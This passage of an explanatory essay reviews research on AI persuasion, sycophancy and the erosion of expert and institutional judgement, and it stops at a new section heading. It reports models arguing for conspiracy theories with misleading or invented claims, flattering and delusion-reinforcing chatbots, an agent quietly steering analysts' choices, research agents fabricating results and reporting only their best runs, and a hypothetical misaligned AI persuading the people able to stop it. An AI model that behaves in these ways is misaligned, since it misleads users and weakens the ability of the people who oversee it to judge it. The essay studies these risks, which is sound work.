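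Corrections also worked well. After the unsafeguarded model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them, and a fresh model rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its original level. The participant who had reached 99% confidence in the theory about aircraft trails ended at 10%.

This makes it less likely that a single deceptive conversation could do permanent damage. But the test conditions were unusually favourable, because the correction came immediately, from a model that had access to the whole conversation and instructions to correct every falsehood. In the earlier example of the regulator whose staff rely on AI summaries, nobody knows that anything needs correcting, and anyone who asked for a second opinion would get it from the same model.

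Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but left it about as good at debunking them. One reason was that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was less convincing than before. The remaining effect came partly from true statements arranged misleadingly. For example, a model could truthfully say that a company's directors sold shares a week before its factory exploded, but leave out that they sold shares every month. A fact-checker would find no error in the statement.

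When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, even without the extra instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that favour the truth, but three of the four leading models in that experiment complied with instructions to mislead. The truth's advantage depends on what developers decide, and the public has little means of knowing if one of them later decides differently.

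### From one conversation to a whole society

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that AI will have comparable influence outside the laboratory. Researchers pay participants to talk about politics, but a campaign first has to get people's attention, which he considers harder than persuading them. Many of the people it reaches also have views that are difficult to shift. He cited an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but too small to transform politics.

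A chatbot's effect on average opinion depends on how many people it reaches and how long the effect lasts. Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 5% of the population and moves their opinions by 10 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. Average opinion has then moved by 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points. If only 14% remains, as at the later follow-up, the shift is 0.07 points. A shift of this size could matter in a very close election, but would not stop a society from noticing a danger.

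Daily use of AI assistants would increase reach the most. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, whereas a campaign has to pay for people's attention. If an assistant reached half the population with the same effect per conversation, the average effect would be 2 points (10 × 0.50 × 0.40). Ordinary conversations with an assistant aren't attempts to persuade, so their effect should be much smaller than 10 points each. But even an assistant that moved its users by 1 point would have the same average effect as the campaign (1 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.2).

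Repetition could also make the effect last. If a user had one persuasive conversation a month, each added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the total shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. These assumptions are generous, because people would probably tire of hearing the same case. Hackenburg and colleagues listed repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

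It is less clear whether regular users become easier or harder to influence. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI moved further than others in whichever direction it argued, but that frequent users were more resistant. Perhaps frequent users had seen it make mistakes. If so, daily use might protect people somewhat, as long as it did not also increase their trust.

The 2-point estimate also assumes that everyone is pushed the same way. Jones and Bergen suggested that AI persuasion on opposing sides might cancel out. If 60% of the people reached heard one side and 40% the other, with equal force, the shift would shrink to 0.4 points. Competing campaigns would partly offset each other this way, but a single popular assistant with a consistent slant would have no such offset, which is why the third premise, that people's errors are correlated, matters so much.

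Population averages are less relevant if a misaligned AI is trying to influence the few people who could stop it. It might already talk to all of them every day. The effect would need to last only until they signed an approval, so the high immediate effects in the experiments would be a better guide than the effects that remained ten months later. However, officials have colleagues and specialist knowledge, and may be harder to persuade than survey volunteers discussing a subject for the first time.

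### Years of use, many subjects and trust in AI

These experiments followed people for at most about ten months after a short conversation. Someone who starts using an assistant every day at fifteen will have used it more than a thousand times by eighteen, and will have no earlier adult opinions to return to. Nobody has compared such people with a group who grew up without AI, and that group may soon be hard to find.

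The experiments also tested persuasion on only one subject at a time. A participant who came to believe something false about immigration could still check it against everything else they knew. If an assistant also gave slightly slanted accounts of the economy, the courts and the newspapers, each distortion could make the others seem more reasonable. Costello and colleagues found a hint of this in an exploratory analysis. Hearing the case for one conspiracy theory also raised people's belief in others that the model had not mentioned.

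None of the researchers tried to persuade people that AI was safe or that its critics were not worth listening to, although these beliefs matter most to the argument about a point of no return. The closest they came was to ask about trust in AI, in Costello and colleagues' first experiment. People who talked to the unsafeguarded GPT-4o trusted AI more afterwards, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale if it had debunked their theory and by 0.52 if it had promoted it. The researchers asked this before telling anyone about the invented evidence.

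## Can agreeable chatbots draw people, and then groups, into false beliefs?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what the AI would argue for. An ordinary assistant usually has no assigned position, but it can still strengthen a user's false belief by agreeing with it. An AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Suppose a new colleague leaves a man out of two meetings, and he tells an assistant that she is trying to get him sacked. A sycophantic assistant tells him he is right to worry, instead of asking, as a good friend would, whether the meetings had anything to do with his work. He then goes back to the office looking for more signs.

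### Why training for approval produces agreement

AI companies first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In a common method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. The company trains another model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People often can't check whether an answer is correct, but they can tell at once whether it agrees with them. If they pick agreeable answers even slightly more often, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, and the language model learns to agree.

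In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and others found that people in Anthropic's data on human choices were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of extra preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers does not record the reason for it. One person may pick an answer because it is correct and another because it is flattering, and the company sees the same click. This is a good reason not to rely only on such choices, but companies can also reward accuracy or penalise agreement directly. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training method to stop agreement from increasing during the second stage.

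### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

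The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks had also failed. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' approval, which it later admitted was the wrong decision. Their approval was a poor check because the model was flattering them. OpenAI reversed the update within days, which suggests that people can notice such a problem. But this flattery was unusually crude, and a milder version might have stayed in use.

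OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

OpenAI tested an October 2025 update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, including some with deluded users. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 92% of the update's responses met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the August version. The improvement in ordinary use is probably smaller, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI found a smaller difference, with 39% fewer undesirable responses than from GPT-4o. All these figures come from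 OpenAI's own evaluations of its 2025 models and mostly concern people in distress, so they are weak evidence about everyday flattery, such as praise for a poor business plan.

### Bad advice that people prefer

Everyday flattery can still affect how people judge themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, on questions about personal matters. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

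The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants received a sycophantic reply about a quarrel, and others received a reply that disapproved of their actions. The table shows the effect of sycophancy.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
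| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from an AI or a human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel from the participant's life, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% better, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to ask the same model again. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

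Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore be due to criticism making people doubt themselves. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments still show that people can prefer an adviser that makes them less likely to reconsider. This is relevant to a loss of recognition, because someone who feels sure they are right has little reason to look for a mistake.

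### How agreement turns a suspicion into a conviction

Repeated agreement can turn a weak suspicion into a strong belief. For example, a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer is reading her private messages, when in fact nobody is. She mentions the idea to an assistant, which replies that her suspicion makes sense. She takes the assistant for a fair judge and assumes it would be twice as likely to agree if the suspicion were true as if it were false.

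By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should double her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which takes her suspicion to about 18%. If she raises the subject four more times and the assistant agrees each time, her suspicion climbs to 31%, 47%, 64% and finally 78% (the final odds are 2⁵:9, or 32:9, and 32/41 ≈ 0.78).

She did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the assistant's agreement was evidence. An assistant that always agrees would have said the same thing if the suspicion were false, so she should have multiplied her odds by one each time and stayed at 10%.

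Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a fuller version of this loop. The user follows Bayes' rule perfectly and starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. It sometimes picks the evidence at random and sometimes picks or invents whatever best supports what she just said. She then revises her belief, which affects the opinion she voices next.

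The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models of the time were sycophantic in 50–70% of their responses.

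Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped, but did not solve the problem. In each round of the simulation, the chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 40% chance of seeming to support the false claim. An impartial chatbot would mention a supporting fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts seems to support the claim, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). So as long as the user keeps voicing the false claim, a chatbot that states only true facts can still give her more evidence for it than against it.

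Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She could watch its replies, estimate how often it was flattering her and discount what it said. She was in more danger from a chatbot that flattered her occasionally than from one that did so nearly all the time, because she soon noticed the near-constant flattery. Combining both remedies still left some risk. The warned user formed false beliefs more often with a chatbot that flattered her using only true statements than with one that made things up, presumably because carefully chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

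Chandra and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, since real people reason less well than the simulated user. But the simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot. The woman who suspects her employer could ask a colleague or a lawyer, and she might do better than a perfect reasoner who has nobody else to ask. The simulation is therefore most relevant to people who have stopped talking to anyone else about the subject.

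### How many people are affected?

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him, but the delusion continued. Chandra and colleagues took his story from *The New York Times*. They also cite the Human Line Project, which had documented almost 300 cases of what people often call "AI psychosis", and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

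Such stories show that a chatbot can take part in a person's delusion, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Clinical case reports add a doctor's examination and the patient's medical history, which can make a suspected cause more or less plausible, but they also describe individuals without a comparison group.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It estimated that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and gave the same estimate for users whose messages contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people and 0.15% 1.2 million.

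These are estimates of how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, not of how many it harmed. Some people with psychosis would use a popular product whatever effect it had on them. The groups also overlap, so we can't add them together. Because the conditions are so rare, OpenAI had to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at how an assistant affected its users' judgement. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations. In a check, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

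The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the conversation gives the user a false picture of the world. For example, a woman who is unhappy in her marriage might come to believe, wrongly, that her husband is having an affair because Claude agreed that he must be. In value-judgement distortion, the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, whose values may replace the user's own. The woman might ask Claude whether her husband is a bad person and adopt its verdict. In action distortion, the user lets the AI make decisions or take actions that ought to express the user's values. She might send her husband a message that Claude wrote, and later feel that it did not come from her. The researchers mainly rated the potential for each distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards.

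They found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, at more than one conversation in 10,000 for each. Claude far more often validated something the user already believed than invented a falsehood. For instance, it answered a claim about secret surveillance with "CONFIRMED". Users would then return with more elaborate claims. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

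In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Most users in the first group expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

These rates are per conversation, and the share of people affected could be much higher. If severe cases of potential reality distortion were spread evenly across users, a person who had 1,000 conversations would have about a 53% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53). The cases almost certainly cluster, because someone who believes in a plot will bring it up repeatedly. The share of users affected must therefore be lower than 53%, but we can't tell how much lower from one week of separate conversations.

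The researchers examined over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see whether the problem was growing. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but a release alone does not easily explain an increase that took several months. The share also rose within the most affected topics, so a shift towards personal subjects could not explain all of the increase.

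Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic errors, people may have stopped complaining about those errors, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, so the rise is weak evidence that AI was damaging people's judgement more than before.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations the researchers had flagged for potential distortion. They also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below-average ones when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. This makes sense, because people can only mark down a harm they recognise, but it means that a company that trains its models on such ratings could reward reality distortion without meaning to. But when the researchers used Anthropic's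 standard reward model to choose between answers to 360 invented prompts, it neither increased nor reduced the distorting answers substantially.

### From private delusions to shared ones

A society can cope with individual delusions in many ways. If one man thinks he is a prophet and another believes he has discovered a new law of physics, neither is likely to convince the other, and both will have relatives who notice. Sycophancy could drive people's beliefs further apart. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation has no preferred conclusion and reinforces whatever the user says. When it did so in every round, half the simulated users became convinced of the truth and half of the falsehood. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes research in which actual models also took both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they heard.

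This is a serious objection to the third premise, that large numbers of people go wrong in the same way, but it is less convincing for trust in AI. The man who thinks he is a prophet and the man with the new law of physics may both conclude that their assistant understands them better than their families do, even if they agree about nothing else. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raised people's trust in a model's competence and integrity by 6–9% in the live chats and in one of the experiments with imagined quarrels. Shared overconfidence in AI would matter more to the argument than a shared belief about physics, and relatives would be much slower to notice it.

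Many people also use the same few models, so a single change can affect them all. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a possible example, drawn from hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found users who thought they had "awakened" a conscious character in their chatbot. Users who didn't know each other reported strikingly similar characters, which talked about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Nearly all the cases she traced had begun with GPT-4o, and their number jumped at the start of April 2025, so she suspected an update of 27 March more than the one OpenAI withdrew a month later.

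These users formed groups, founded forums and shared "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also posted long manifestos, many explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. The Sydney character had already spread through training data, though nobody intended it to.

Lopez's research was informal. She did not count the people involved, and she saw only those who posted publicly. Moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts quickly, so the groups mostly ended up talking among themselves. She compared the characters to parasites because most of them reinforced their users' false beliefs, though she thought that many cases were harmless and that psychosis was the exception. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that the users might be misguided altruists who believed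 they were helping fellow conscious beings. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. Lopez's cases show that people who have never met can get much the same unusual belief from the same model, and then organise around it.

The people she found may have been more vulnerable than most. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. If only such people are at risk, sycophancy is a public health problem and is unlikely to make a whole society lose its judgement. Milder effects seem more general. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy influenced people regardless of age, personality or experience of AI. But those effects were modest, and a society could still regulate AI sensibly even if many of its members were too sure they had been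 right in a quarrel.

Flattery of a few powerful people might do more damage than flattery of the public. Chandra and colleagues mention that very rich or powerful people can seem detached from reality, and that this is commonly explained by "yes-men", subordinates who agree with everything their superior says. Such a person may have only one or two advisers who dare to disagree, and may find an assistant more pleasant to consult. A well-designed assistant could also help, since it has no job to lose and could tell a minister what her staff will not. Whether it helps or harms depends on how the company trained it, and a minister who likes its answers may struggle to judge whether it is flattering her.

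## What happens to judgement when experts and institutions rely on AI?

Regulators, judges, doctors and scientists should be harder to mislead than the public because they know their subjects, and many have a duty to check advice before acting on it. If they kept their judgement, they might recognise a problem with AI even after most other people had stopped looking for one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption about experts who hand work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. People usually assume that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, but the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

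### Experts whose choices followed a coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial for Anthropic. The trial recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means using statistics to find out whether one thing caused another. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to assess a paid advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

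The analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and had instructions to back down if the evidence went against it. Nobody told the analysts about this. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the options, and Obozrevatel's news report on the trial, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent.

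| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for the money spent | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally, or larger farms more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Compare their results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group changed | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those in the programme | 81% |

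On average, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have matched it about half the time. We would see an 86% match if the coin determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% without regard to the agent (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when an AI agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

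Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, but they were poor at saying where their reasons had come from. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify the choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. Wright (2026) reported in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin toss.

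The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. This difference was not quite statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold for deciding whether it was worth the money, so the agent had less scope to influence them. There was no clear evidence that the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate.

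But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore follow the numbers faithfully and still make the recommendation favoured by the agent's leanings, which were set by coin toss.

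TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and sensible argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. That is fair for any single choice, because both options were defensible. But the same kind of analyst would have been convinced of the opposite if the coin had landed the other way, which suggests that many did not think hard about the option the agent left out. An agent that argued both sides might have had less influence.

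The trial has other limits. It used one task, the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, and the analysts knew statistics but not farming. Experienced farmers might have resisted the agent more, particularly over how to measure a farm's productivity.

The agent also seems to have helped. Eleven more analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, those eleven had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the agent.

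In a separate analysis of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This is some reassurance that people remain in charge, but the analysts in the trial also made every choice themselves, and a record of who made each decision would not have shown how much the agent influenced the analysts.

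### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

An expert who isn't sure of an answer can say so and ask for more evidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit uncertainty. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could see an answer from an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

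In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
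| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When participants were not paid, those with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some of the people with AI must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

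Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked the AI for advice on fewer questions (in the third experiment, 4.5 out of six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. In the third and fourth experiments, people with AI also became more willing to decline to answer. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. With these payments, guessing is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, people with AI answered 14% of the questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, which works out to a loss of about 39 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 4 cents.

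Marcoccia and colleagues concluded that AI affected people's willingness to use their judgement more than their ability to use it, because payment partly restored their judgement. They also argued that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films has a reason to trust it on the colour of a uniform, and three newer models the researchers tried frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show what happens when people trust AI in an area where it fails without warning, not that using it in general would leave them worse off. Nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right.

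Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar problem with reasoning. They gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, a kettle and a mug cost £22 together, and the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. Many people say the mug costs £2, but it costs £1.

Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI gave correct answers. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny instead of using intuition or careful thought. The term may overstate what the experiments can show, because a person might surrender on a puzzle but not on a decision that affects their patients or their career.

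### Losing the skill to check

Expertise seems to offer some protection. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied AI-assisted investment decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the 152 participants who rated themselves as beginner or intermediate investors moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 who rated themselves as advanced or expert. The more experienced group also rated the AI higher on moral trust, so they may have resisted its advice because they could assess it, rather than because they were more suspicious of the AI.

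If so, experts who lose their skills could lose this protection. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before their clinics introduced it. Regular use of AI may have made them less attentive or less practised. But the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the decline. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a few months without AI.

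Some of Anthropic's own staff have noticed something similar. HotNews' *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* describes the company's August 2025 study of its engineers and researchers, which had 132 participants and included 53 detailed interviews. Participants felt more productive, but some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and check code. One said that when producing something is so quick and easy, it is harder to take the time to learn. The study reports impressions and did not measure skill, but the impressions come from people whose work includes checking AI.

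A job can also lose its skilled parts without anyone getting worse at them. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that people tended to use Claude for tasks that require more education than the average task in the American economy. If AI took over these tasks, travel agents would plan fewer trips and spend more time issuing tickets, while property managers would do less accounting and more negotiating. New travel agents might then never learn to tell a good itinerary from a bad one.

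### How an institution could lose the ability to check

To check AI advice, an institution needs people with the knowledge and time to question it, and records that did not come from the same AI. It could lose all of these through a series of reasonable cost cuts. Suppose a ministry uses AI to estimate rents and finds that the estimates closely match the results of an expensive household survey. It cancels the survey, and the statisticians who ran it retire. If the estimates start to go wrong five years later, the ministry will have nothing to compare them with and nobody who remembers how to collect the figures.

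Courts have an advantage here because each side has a motive to find mistakes in the other's case. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders. This protection would be weaker if both sides' lawyers and the judge's clerks relied on the same model to research the law.

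Newspapers and ministries have made similar mistakes. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that included nonexistent books, which readers spotted. Later that year Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed references to research that did not exist. In all these cases someone outside the institution could find the mistake by looking something up. A newsroom that had lost its specialist reporters, or a ministry that had lost its analysts, would find it much harder to notice when a true but one-sided summary left out the most important fact.

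NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. Both invented results when experiments did not go as expected. They also ran the same experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to discover this, and warned that researchers who used such systems could publish false results without knowing it. Developers of these systems replied that people should check the work at every stage, but researchers under pressure to publish may not do so.

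Selective analysis can mislead people even when an AI agent invents nothing. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried several reasonable analyses and then preferred the ones that fitted their assigned belief. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can try far more analyses with little effort. A reader who sees only the final analysis may find nothing wrong with it.

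AI safety teams matter most to the argument about a point of no return, because they are supposed to discover whether a model is misaligned. Wright notes that they largely rely on agents to review records of other AI systems' reasoning. Some reliance is unavoidable, because no human team could read all of those records. But safety researchers also make the kind of judgement calls that Anthropic's analysts made, such as which behaviour to test and whether an ambiguous result is worrying. If an agent influenced those calls, a team could conclude that a model was safe even though nobody had falsified a test or hidden a result.

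### Could AI destroy institutions by working as intended?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey go much further, arguing that the design of AI systems is incompatible with the rule of law, universities, a free press and civic life. They argue that these institutions are valuable because they can adapt while remaining legitimate. This requires transparency, cooperation and accountability, as well as people inside the institutions who are willing to take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done.

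Hartzog and Silbey think AI undermines judgement in institutions in three connected ways. It erodes expertise, because people hand over the work that would have taught them. It cuts short decision-making, in which people would otherwise have to give reasons and answer objections. And it isolates people from colleagues who might have disagreed with them. For example, a junior reporter who used to ask her editor whether a source was reliable might now ask a chatbot. She may get a good answer, but her editor won't hear about the source or be able to tell her the reasons for distrusting him.

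This means AI could weaken an institution even if its advice was accurate and nobody misused it. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with the two professors in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, stressed that they were not mainly worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. Anthropic's research on its own staff offers some support for their point about isolation. Claude had become the first place staff took questions they would once have put to colleagues, and one employee said that less experienced people now came to them less often.

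*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) warns that without rules to limit the spread of AI, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution". Institutions have some choice over how they use AI, which makes this conclusion harder to accept. A court could use it to transcribe hearings and still require judges to write their own reasons. A university could let students use it for some assignments and examine them in person on others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who praised the paper highly in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, still wanted its title to refer to generative AI, because the criticism applied to current systems and not to every kind of AI that people might build.

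AI's effects are also difficult to separate from those of older problems. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling for years. A newspaper that laid off half its reporters before chatbots existed was already less able to check what it printed. AI might make this worse, or it might let the remaining reporters search documents they would never have had time to read.

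### When it makes sense to defer

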